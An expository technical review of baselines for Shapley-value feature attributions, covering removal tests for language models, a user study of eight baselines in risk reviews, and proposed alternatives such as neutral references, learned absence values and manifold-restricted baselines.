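The finding that random beats conditional on short reviews has no direct bearing on large language models, because Lu used GPT-4 to rank words and didn't explain its outputs. The BERT and RoBERTa models that Lu used have a little over 100 million parameters each and choose from a short list of labels. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often from a much longer prompt.

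The common ways of removing a word also change:

- Mask: BERT's pretraining taught it to treat a special token as a hidden word. Most generative models have no such token. An analyst can write "blank" or a row of underscores, but the model may take this as a puzzle and guess the missing word.
- Space: this keeps the other words in order, but it can change how the software splits the text into tokens.
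- Deletion: this works with any model. In a prompt, though, it can change the task. Without "not", "do not translate this" asks for a translation.
- Resampling: BERT fills a gap using the words on both sides. A model that reads from left to right can't do this directly, so the analyst has to ask it to rewrite the passage or use another model. A better generator also makes the problem with predictable words worse.

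The scores also need adjusting for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is about 0.005, so comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.005, however good the explanation is. If removing a word lowers every token's probability by 10%, the log-odds score is −5.3 for the whole answer but would be −0.11 for a one-token answer. Averaging the log-probability over tokens avoids both problems, but the routine tokens may then outweigh a few decisive ones, such as the "yes" at the start of an answer.

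The same circularity applies here, because it follows from the definition of a removal test, whatever the model. A fair comparison on a large language model would score every baseline under every removal method. Using mask, space, deletion and resampling as both baselines and removal methods gives 16 combinations. If each baseline wins only when the test removes words the same way, the scores reflect that match. There would be much stronger evidence for a baseline that also won under the other three removal methods.

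## Eight baselines compared by metrics and by human reviewers

Removal tests score explanations without human reviewers. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) scored eight baselines with such metrics, then gave the same explanations to people who had to judge risky cases. The team is from the University of Porto and Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

The researchers used five tabular datasets, covering pregnancy risk (6 features), German loan applications (20), income (10), home-equity credit (22) and card payments from a real fraud-detection system (54). On each, they trained a logistic regression model and LightGBM, a model built from many small decision trees.

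Six of the eight baselines appeared in earlier examples: zeros, the mean, uniform draws, the random baseline (called "marginal" in the paper), the version that draws each feature separately ("joint-marginal") and the conditional baseline. The seventh, counterfactual, replaces absent features with values from altered cases that would get a different prediction. The eighth, "filtered conditional", draws from cases whose model output falls in a chosen range, such as low-risk cases. Despite its name, it does not depend on the present features, so it is a random baseline with a restricted pool of references. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out the interventional baseline because it needs strong causal assumptions and takes too long for systems that must respond in milliseconds.

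### One network design for all eight

Shapley software uses different shortcuts for different baselines, so two explanations can differ because of the software alone. To avoid this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used one design of neural network throughout. It takes in a case and outputs all its attributions in one step. Training works as follows:

1. Take a training case and sample four coalitions.
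2. Compute v(S) for each coalition under the chosen baseline. The baselines that sample use 100 background cases.
3. Add v(∅) to the network's attributions for the features in S.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between that sum and v(S), giving very small and very large coalitions the most weight.

With this weighting, and with the attributions forced to add up correctly, the optimal attributions are the Shapley values. Only v changes between baselines, so each baseline presumably had its own trained copy of the network.

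### No baseline leads on every metric

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the explanations on five properties:

- Sparsity: how far a few features hold most of the credit.
- Sensitivity: how far the attributions move when the input changes slightly, divided by the change in the model's output. Less is better.
- Contrast: the same ratio for an altered case on the other side of the decision threshold. More is better.
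- Deletion: the score described earlier for images, but based on how uncertain the model becomes. Lower is better.
- Insertion: its counterpart, also based on uncertainty. Higher is better.

The first three columns below give average ranks, from 1 (best) to 8.

| Baseline | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Contrast | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.97 ± 2.74 | 4.10 ± 2.86 | 4.40 ± 2.99 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.20 |
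| Mean | 4.39 ± 2.39 | 5.21 ± 1.84 | 4.65 ± 1.56 | 0.19 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.13 |
| Uniform | 5.25 ± 2.30 | 2.81 ± 1.73 | 6.09 ± 2.20 | 0.15 ± 0.24 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |
| Random | 4.40 ± 1.34 | 3.66 ± 1.57 | 4.14 ± 1.93 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 ± 1.95 | 3.51 ± 1.50 | 5.38 ± 1.22 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| Conditional | 5.68 ± 1.65 | 4.73 ± 1.66 | 3.92 ± 1.09 | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
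| Counterfactual | 5.17 ± 2.23 | 5.21 ± 2.66 | 5.94 ± 1.97 | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 ± 1.31 | 6.77 ± 1.42 | 1.47 ± 0.69 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |

Zero has the best deletion score, and uniform has the best sensitivity rank. Filtered conditional has the best results on the other three metrics but the worst sensitivity rank. Many of the gaps between baselines are small relative to the spreads. On deletion, zero is first and counterfactual is last, but their scores differ by only 0.09, and each has a spread of 0.08. Zero's ranks are especially variable. Their spread on all three ranked metrics is larger than the standard deviation of a rank picked at random from 1 to 8, which is about 2.3. Zero probably did very well on some combinations of dataset and model and very badly on others.

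The zero baseline's deletion score also depends on which values replaced the deleted features, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues don't state. If they used zeros, the test favoured the zero baseline. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) found that zero-based explanations do worse in such tests as the replacement values move away from zero.

Sensitivity and contrast conflict partly because of how they are defined. Both divide the change in the attributions by the change in the output, but a high ratio is bad for sensitivity and good for contrast. Anything that makes attributions larger overall tends to raise both. In the opening loan example, the applicant's risk is 0.7 and the attributions add up to 0.3. If a filtered pool contains only low-risk cases and averages 0.1, the attributions must add up to 0.6. That could help explain why filtered conditional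 is first on contrast and last on sensitivity, while uniform is the reverse. It can't explain why the counterfactual baseline does poorly on both.

If we ignore the spreads, zero beats the mean on all five metrics and so dominates it. The human results don't favour zero.

### What the reviewers saw and decided

Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each on average. Many participants knew machine learning and Shapley values well, but for every dataset, most participants reported no knowledge of the subject area.

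For each case, reviewers saw the model's score, the raw feature values and a bar chart of the four largest attributions. They also saw short reasons generated from the attributions, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Reviewers chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. They couldn't go back to earlier cases.

Each reviewer saw cases under different conditions (a within-subjects design), so a naturally confident reviewer wouldn't distort the comparison. Reviewers didn't know which baseline each chart used, and some cases came with no explanation, as a control. The analysis adjusted for dataset, model, case difficulty and reviewer experience.

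Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. If reviewers call an average explanation clear 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.52 raises that to about 70%, and one of 0.57 lowers it to about 46%.

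In the table below, the clarity ratios compare each baseline with the average explanation, while the accuracy and confidence ratios compare it with no explanation. The confidence ratios use the odds of giving a higher rating. The last column is a multiplier on the median review time, so 1.16 means 16% longer. The ± values are standard errors.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence | Median time |
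|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 1.16 ± 0.05 |
| Mean | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.17 ± 0.14 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.03 ± 0.04 |
| Uniform | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 1.11 ± 0.05 |
| Random | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.01 ± 0.04 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.06 ± 0.05 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.04 |
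| Counterfactual | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.04 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 1.04 ± 0.05 |

No baseline reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, but the study could have missed effects large enough to matter to a bank. If reviewers are right 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with one is about 76% to 87% for the joint-marginal baseline and about 68% to 81% for the random baseline.

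Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also conclude that the choice of baseline has no meaningful effect on review time, but this holds mainly for the slowest reviews. The zero baseline made the median review 16% longer and the quickest reviews 29% longer, which fits its low clarity rating.

The clearest effects are on what reviewers felt. They found joint-marginal explanations clearer than average, and zero and filtered conditional ones more confusing. The conditional, counterfactual and mean baselines raised their confidence. Going by the printed standard errors, all six results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight baselines. The lower clarity of uniform and the higher confidence under filtered conditional pass the usual 5% threshold, but not after the correction. The abstract calls the rise in confidence consistent across explanations, which is too strong because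 the increase could be noise for half of the baselines.

### Why zero may have been confusing

Joint-marginal got the best clarity rating, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that attributions that are true to the model may be easier for people to follow. The other ratings don't fit this suggestion, because reviewers found zero, uniform and filtered conditional the most confusing, and these are also true to the model. The conditional baseline, which is true to the data instead, did slightly better than the random one.

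Joint-marginal's lead over the random baseline is also doubtful. The two rank features similarly, and their attributions are identical for a linear model. Their confidence intervals for clarity overlap (1.19 to 1.94 for joint-marginal, 0.93 to 1.49 for random).

The reference point may explain more. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the risk score for each year of age and the average age is 45. A 25-year-old's age then gets −0.20 with the mean as the reference but +0.25 with zero. The second number is correct as a comparison with someone aged zero, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the comparison will see youth counted as a risk, perhaps with a sentence saying an age of 25 is high. Zero is even more arbitrary for categories, because the researchers coded them as numbers and the code 0 has no special meaning.

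This explanation is untested, but it would account for the gap between the metrics and the ratings, because none of the five metrics penalises a baseline that a reader would find absurd.

### Metrics that didn't predict the ratings

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then used each explanation's metric scores to predict the ratings it received, again adjusting for the case and the reviewer. None of the usual metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. They conclude that such metrics are useful for debugging but can't replace tests with people.

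The advice is sound, but the chart limits what the analysis can establish. The researchers calculated sparsity over all of a case's features, while reviewers saw only four bars. On the fraud data, reviewers couldn't tell whether the other 50 features shared a lot of credit or none, so sparsity was unlikely to predict their reactions.

Case difficulty mattered more than most differences between baselines. When the model's output was one unit more uncertain on the study's scale, the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by 56%. When its score was one unit further from the truth, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%. Cases that mislead a model may also be hard for people, so the second drop doesn't by itself show that reviewers were following the model.

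### Whether higher confidence is automation bias

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues look for this bias in the gap between confidence and accuracy. They see a severe risk because several baselines raised confidence without raising accuracy.

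That is weaker evidence than it may sound. Suppose reviewers are right in 80% of their decisions but strongly confident in only 40%. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of strongly confident decisions to about 51%, which might only correct their underconfidence. Greater confidence in wrong decisions would be worrying, but the published results don't separate right decisions from wrong ones. They also don't show whether explanations made people agree with the model more often.

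*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure, which is how often someone first judges correctly and then switches after wrong advice. This requires a decision both before and after the advice appears, but the risk reviewers made only one decision.

Other studies of explanations disagree about how common the problem is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Only five of the 37 reviewers in the baseline comparison were professionals, and the baselines' effects on them weren't reported separately, so the confidence results may not apply to a fraud department. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026)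 measured agreement directly, using fairness explanations for parole decisions. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without an explanation and 56.6% with one. Neither this difference nor the difference in confidence was significant.

### How well the study tested the conditional baseline

The conditional explanations were approximations based on a conditional distribution that was itself estimated. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues estimated it by giving more weight to background cases near the case being explained. With 100 background cases and up to 54 features, few can be close matches. As with the similar-rows method that Aas and colleagues tested, loose matching moves the result towards the random baseline.

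The network then had to reproduce those values. To check it, they compared its output with a slower, more precise calculation for the same baseline. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which both put the same feature first:

| Baseline | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Conditional | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

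So the network put the wrong feature first in more than a third of the conditional explanations. Judging by the other two columns, about one of the four bars on the screen typically showed a feature that didn't belong there. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues argue that the differences they found come from the baselines, not from approximation error. That is plausible for zero, but the two baselines that raised confidence most are also the two the network reproduced worst. Approximation error can't be the whole explanation, though, because the mean baseline raised confidence almost as much with a Recall@1 of 0.83.

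A follow-up could settle this with little computation. The study used at most 200 test cases per dataset, and a user study doesn't need answers in milliseconds, so the researchers could compute the slower values in advance and show those.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend the conditional baseline for clarity, along with the random and joint-marginal baselines, but also warn against it because it inflates confidence. Its clarity ratio of 1.23 is not significantly above average, and the counterfactual baseline, which they don't recommend for clarity, scored 1.25. On these numbers, the joint-marginal baseline is the better-supported choice for designers who want explanations to feel clear, at least for tabular risk reviews like these. They caution that images and text may give different results.

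People can also find an explanation clear without understanding it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with a total of 147 people and found that non-technical users of SHAP explanations rated their own understanding lower once someone examined it. The risk reviewers never had to predict the model's output or say which change would alter it, so they may have rated some charts "clear" because the charts matched what they already believed.

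### Few user studies isolate the baseline

This may be the only published user study that varies the baseline and holds everything else fixed. Goedhart, Birbil and Faisal (2026) describe experiments on subtypes of explanation as "largely nonexistent", and their own experiment compares feature importance with two kinds of counterfactual explanation.

Studies that include several Shapley methods usually vary more than the baseline. In *RankSHAP* (2024), 30 people used attributions to reorder search results and guess the search query. Those who saw the new method did at least 30.9% better than those who saw the others, but the methods differ in their whole approach. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people compared four kinds of image heatmap, but the researchers varied the fill-in for hidden regions only on benchmarks.

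Baselines are worth testing with people. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man by comparing him first with the general population and then with other older men. In the second comparison, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and the other features changed order. They argue that an epidemiologist would want the second comparison, but they evaluated it with removal tests rather than by asking epidemiologists.

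Health professionals who discussed SHAP charts in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the bars and colours, but some wanted a reference to compare against and asked for lines marking normal or threshold values. An experiment could show reviewers the same attributions with and without a plain statement of the comparison, such as "compared with the average applicant". If the statement made a zero attribution much less confusing, the problem would lie partly in the labelling.

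## Baselines designed to replace the common ones

Several researchers have designed new baselines to avoid the weaknesses of the common ones. Most change what replaces an absent feature, but Lu's uncertainty reweighting keeps the replacement and adjusts the prediction instead. Each does well on the criterion it was designed for, so testing it on other criteria is more informative.

### References meant to be neutral

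A refused loan applicant may want to know why her score fell short of the bank's cut-off. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) look for a reference input that the model scores exactly at the cut-off, because neither a row of zeros nor the average applicant represents the cut-off.

Many inputs have that score, so Izzo and colleagues need a rule for picking one. For a network with a single layer, where each feature pushes the output in only one direction, they set every feature to the same percentile, counted from its least favourable end, and raise that percentile until the output reaches the cut-off. At 60, for example, income would be at its 60th percentile and debt at its 40th.

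For deeper networks, they work backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find a separate reference for each unit in an expanded first hidden layer. When income is absent, it can then take different values in different parts of the network, so v(S) may not be the model's output for any single applicant. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

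They tested the method by replacing each case's top features with averages and retraining the model. The random baseline did best on 100 synthetic datasets, and the neutral reference did best on data about credit-card defaults. In another test, only the neutral reference brought the model's log odds steadily to zero as features were removed. But the log odds were bound to end at zero, because they had chosen a reference with a score of 0.5, which is equivalent to log odds of zero.

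"Neutral" also has several meanings. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, uses the model's average prediction, while Lu's maximum-entropy criterion makes all labels equally likely. Watson describes a loan applicant called Ruth, whose predicted chance of success is 0.73, which is above the average of 0.70 but below the 0.74 the bank requires for approval.

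| Meaning of "neutral" | Reference score | Total credit for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes equally likely (Lu) | 0.50 | +0.23 |
| The model's average (Hentschel) | 0.70 | +0.03 |
| The bank's cut-off (Izzo and colleagues) | 0.74 | −0.01 |

Even the sign of the total attribution depends on which meaning of "neutral" we choose. Two banks using the same model with different cut-offs would also need different baselines, so we can't say what is neutral until we know what the reader is asking.

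### Reference values learned from the model

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, start from a different idea. They want the reference to remove everything a feature contributed without adding anything new. To check this, they split the model's output into effects that appear only when every feature in a group is present. They call these groups "causal patterns", although the patterns describe the model's calculations and not causes in the world. For two features, the joint effect is

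U(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

Shapley values split each effect equally among the features involved in it. For example, let f = (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3), which outputs 1 at the input (3,4). With the reference (2,3), the only effect is a joint effect of 1, so each feature gets ½. With the reference (1,1), the constant is 2, the individual effects are −4 for x1 and −3 for x2, and the joint effect is 6, so x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 0. Ren and colleagues treat the first explanation as correct because it describes the model most simply.

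However, simplicity doesn't single out one reference here. With the reference (3,3), the only effect is 1 for x2, so x2 gets all the credit. Simplicity doesn't single out a reference in the moving-company example either, where (0,0) leaves one joint effect and (1,0) leaves one effect for lifting. Requiring a single reference to work for many applicants would favour (0,0). That is reasonable if we want to describe the model's structure, but it ignores whom the applicant is being compared with.

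Ren and colleagues measured how much of the original effects remained after masking, together with any new effects. Lower is better:

| Images | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.174 | 0.304 | 0.416 | 0.378 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.729 | 0.403 | 0.121 |

The learned values perform clearly better, but on the criterion that defines them. Ren and colleagues also list heavy computation as a drawback. A less obvious drawback applies to any reference fitted to a model. If ten models each have their own reference, the explanation of the averaged model may differ from the average of the ten explanations.

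### Weighting the output by how common the input is

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep a fixed reference r but try to stop off-distribution inputs from dominating the result. They multiply the model's output by the data density p, which is high for common inputs and close to zero for nearly impossible ones:

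v(S) = f(x_S, r_T) × p(x_S, r_T)

They call this the joint baseline, and a random version averages it over many references. They prove that the joint baseline is the only value function with a certain set of properties, most of which treat the model and the density alike. One property, robustness, means that v(S) can change only slightly if the change to the model, multiplied by the density, is small everywhere.

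The conditional baseline lacks this property because it divides by the density of the present features. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 has a certain income. Changing the model's output for only those applicants affects very little of the data, but it can completely change the conditional v(S) for that income. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' guarantee, which does not give rare inputs less weight.

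Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data to depend on sex, then retrained it so that the dependence reversed on unrealistic inputs. The two networks agreed on over 99% of test cases. Credit for sex fell sharply under the fixed and random baselines, by more than half under two conditional estimates, and only slightly under the joint baseline. One of the conditional estimates comes from a separate network that predicts the output from the present features. For that estimate, Yeh and colleagues tampered with the separate network instead of the original model, which is a different attack but one that should also concern auditors.

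Taufiq and colleagues object that the joint baseline explains f × p and not f. In their example, x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features and the model is f = exp(x1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the model exactly:

f × p = exp(−x2²/2) / 2π

The random version therefore gives x1 an attribution of zero, even though x1 is the only feature the model uses. A model that returns 0.8 for everyone also gets nonzero attributions whenever the applicant and the reference are not equally common. I think this objection is decisive for anyone who wants to explain the model's prediction.

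Yeh and colleagues' own results on 50 photographs show the same problem. They ran the Deletion test on both f × p and f, with lower scores being better:

| Baseline | Score on f × p | Score on f |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Fixed | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint baseline is best at finding pixels that affect f × p, but the fixed baseline is better at finding those that affect the model's output. The joint baseline also scored highest on a third test, which measures the correlation between the total attribution of a random set of pixels and the drop caused by removing them. The correlation was 0.182 for the joint baseline, 0.132 for the fixed one and 0.119 for the conditional one. Yeh and colleagues call the drop only the "function drop", which could mean a drop in f or in f × p.

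### Discarding unrealistic draws

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise of their own, the manifold-restricted baseline. It draws absent features as the interventional baseline does, then discards any input outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

Z might contain every input whose density is above a threshold, or every input that a classifier labels realistic. If no feature influences another, the draws come from the random baseline and the method needs no further causal knowledge.

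The model's behavior outside Z cannot affect these attributions. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among baselines that average over draws and have this protection, theirs is as close as possible to the interventional one in total variation distance. They acknowledge that shrinking Z protects against more tampering but moves the attributions further from the interventional values.

The extreme case is the earlier data where x1 and x2 are always equal. Let Z contain only (0,0) and (1,1), assume that neither feature influences the other, and explain f = x1 at (1,1). When x2 is set to 1, the possible inputs are (0,1) and (1,1), and the method discards (0,1). So v(2) = 1, and each feature gets 0.25. These attributions are identical to the conditional ones, and they credit x2 even though the model ignores it. Adding the term 10·x1(1 − x2) to the model doesn't change them, so the protection against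 tampering works.

Taufiq and colleagues' method guarantees zero credit for an unused feature only if no feature influences another and Z limits each feature separately, as a rectangle does. The realistic region for correlated features rarely has that shape. Taufiq and colleagues argue that zero credit could be misleading when these conditions don't hold, because a model that uses the feature might give the same outputs inside Z as one that ignores it. Janzing and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they want to explain what the particular program does with its inputs.

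In a simulation with 500 cases, the true function used only x1, and x2 had a correlation of 0.85 with x1. Taufiq and colleagues counted how often each method ranked x2 first. The interventional baseline never ranked it first, while the manifold-restricted baseline did in 4% of cases, the random joint baseline in about 20% and the conditional baseline in over 30%. They then altered the function outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. After this change, the interventional baseline ranked x2 first in more than half the cases, and the manifold-restricted baseline did in about 10%, the lowest rate of any method.

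The interventional baseline therefore scores best unless someone has tampered with the model, in which case the manifold-restricted baseline does. Both comparisons treat the interventional values of the original function as the ground truth, so the conditional baseline is unlikely to score best in either.

In a further test, using data on defendants and on crime rates, Taufiq and colleagues built classifiers that relied only on race for realistic inputs and on two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. Their method ranked race first for most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first. But this was not a neutral comparison, because they had made those columns correlate with race to expose a weakness of the conditional baseline.

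### What averaging over references does

An analyst who can't justify any one reference might compute the attributions for many and average them. If v_r is the value function for reference r, linearity gives

average of φ_i(v_r) = φ_i(average of v_r)

The right-hand side is the attribution under the random baseline for that pool of references, which is Merrick and Taly's earlier result.

Averaging therefore means choosing a pool of references instead of a single reference. In the moving-company example, averaging over the references (0,0) and (1,0) with equal weights gives attributions of (0.25, 0.75), while averaging over the full applicant pool gives (0.05, 0.45).

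Averaging different kinds of baseline doesn't help either. For f = x1 at (1,1) with a correlation of 0.8, the random attributions are (1, 0) and the conditional ones are (0.6, 0.4), so their average is (0.8, 0.2). This is wrong both for finding out which inputs the model uses and for measuring how informative each feature is.

### Choosing the pool to fit the question

If we have to choose a pool anyway, we can choose one that suits the question. We can return to Ruth's example with a simplified model and invented averages. The score falls by 0.005 for each month of the loan's duration and rises by 0.01 for each $1,000 in savings. Ruth wants a 26-month loan and has $3,000 saved.

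| Ruth compared with | Their average score | Duration | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (30 months, $2,000) | 0.70 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Accepted applicants (16 months, $2,000) | 0.77 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Applicants at the cut-off (22 months, $2,000) | 0.74 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The comparison with all applicants is correct but nearly useless to her, because the bank refused her and the explanation lists only points in her favour. The comparison with accepted applicants shows that her loan is longer than theirs tend to be, but not how much shorter it needs to be. She could reach 0.74 by shortening it by two months, while the accepted applicants' average is ten months shorter than hers.

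Setting the reference score at the cut-off fixes the sum of the Shapley values but not how that sum is divided among the features. A reference applicant with an 18-month loan and no savings also scores 0.74. Compared with that applicant, Ruth gets −0.04 for duration and +0.03 for savings.

In 2022, Albini and colleagues proposed a counterfactual baseline that uses a pool of altered cases near the decision boundary. Hentschel explains that the attributions then add up to roughly the gap between the prediction and the boundary, but that the method depends on generating realistic cases, which is hard with many features. In a user study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, a baseline of this kind did not reliably improve accuracy.

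Hentschel selects real cases instead of generating them. Their predictions must be close to a chosen level, which is normally the model's average but can also be a decision threshold. These references are realistic, but the method copies the applicant's features onto them, so the model can still receive off-distribution inputs. Hentschel acknowledges this and treats the choice between random and conditional filling-in as a separate issue.

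Hentschel calls the pool of inputs with predictions near the average "canonical", but the full dataset has the same average prediction and can give different attributions. One of the paper's examples is f = (x1 − 1)² + x2, with independent standard normal features. The average output is 2, and the output at (0,0) is 1. With the full population as the baseline, x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 0, which makes sense because x2 is average. With Hentschel's pool, they get about −0.44 and −0.56, because inputs with predictions near 2 tend to have a higher x2. Both baselines explain why the output is 1 below average, and I see no reason to call either canonical.

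Hentschel's method removes one source of noise, the random choice of pool. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, explanations from different random pools of 100 images shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. Hentschel's pool gives the same explanation every time because a fixed rule selects it. Any other fixed pool, including the full training data, would do the same.

### When the user's goals select the reference

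Watson's rational Shapley values let the user's beliefs and preferences decide the comparison. The user specifies what Watson calls a relevant subspace, which consists of the outcome to compare with, the features to hold fixed and the way the others may vary. The algorithm computes attributions for several such subspaces. For each one, it finds the action that would then look best to the user and how much benefit the user would expect from it. It keeps the subspace with the highest expected benefit.

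For the real Ruth, Watson used successful applicants with similar demographic characteristics as the baseline. The Shapley values, in log odds, were −0.115 for the loan's duration, +0.128 for her job and +0.061 for the loan amount. He points out that she can act on the duration. However, the largest negative value was −0.168 for her age, which she can't change.

All her attributions add up to −0.081. If everyone in the comparison group scored at least 0.76, as Watson's account of the experiment suggests, the total should be −0.13 or lower. Either the group was broader or the estimates were imprecise.

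Another experiment uses two invented diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical records. Bert would rather eat less fat, and Ernie would rather eat fewer carbohydrates. Bert's explanation attributes 95 points of predicted disease progression to body mass index and 29 to blood pressure, while Ernie's attributes 43 and 67. Both explanations can be correct because they compare the same record with different groups. But Watson invented the preferences and their payoffs, and the experiment doesn't test whether either man would choose a better diet after seeing his explanation.

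Watson's example of a defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS shows a more serious problem with the selection rule. Suing is worth 5 if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. If the defendant thinks the chance of bias is q, suing has an expected value of 6q − 1. An explanation that raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the expected value from 2.6 to 3.8, even though the defendant would sue either way and the tool hasn't changed.

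Watson prefers his method here because it recommends the same action with a higher expected reward. A misleading explanation that exaggerated the bias would pass the same test. He answers a general worry about confirmation bias by noting that a suitable group may not exist, that small groups give unstable results, and that users should disclose their choices. These safeguards are useful, but an explanation can still score well under his rule because it is persuasive. It would be better to judge each explanation by the results of the decisions it leads to when the truth is known.

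### Tests outside each proposal's own criterion

None of these papers shows that a new baseline dominates the common ones, and independent tests are scarce. Taufiq and colleagues tested the random joint baseline and found shortcomings, but they were promoting an alternative. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a filtered conditional baseline much like Hentschel's pool and got mixed results.

Better experiments could change this assessment, but they can't remove the conflict over unused features. In the earlier example, the models f = x1 and g = x2 agree on every real case. Learned references and Hentschel's pools still give them different explanations, as any fixed reference or pool does. A manifold-restricted baseline with a tight Z gives them the same explanation, but it credits the feature each model doesn't use.

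The joint baseline with reference (0,0) gives attributions of (0.25, 0.25) for both models at (1,1). It also credits the unused feature, and its attributions sum to 0.5, while the difference in prediction is 1.

The manifold-restricted baseline might still be the best choice for someone who wants interventional attributions but doesn't trust the model on unrealistic inputs. For a fair test, someone other than Taufiq and colleagues would have to design the models and the tampering. The test would also have to vary Z, since an analyst with a new dataset won't know in advance where to draw Z's boundary.
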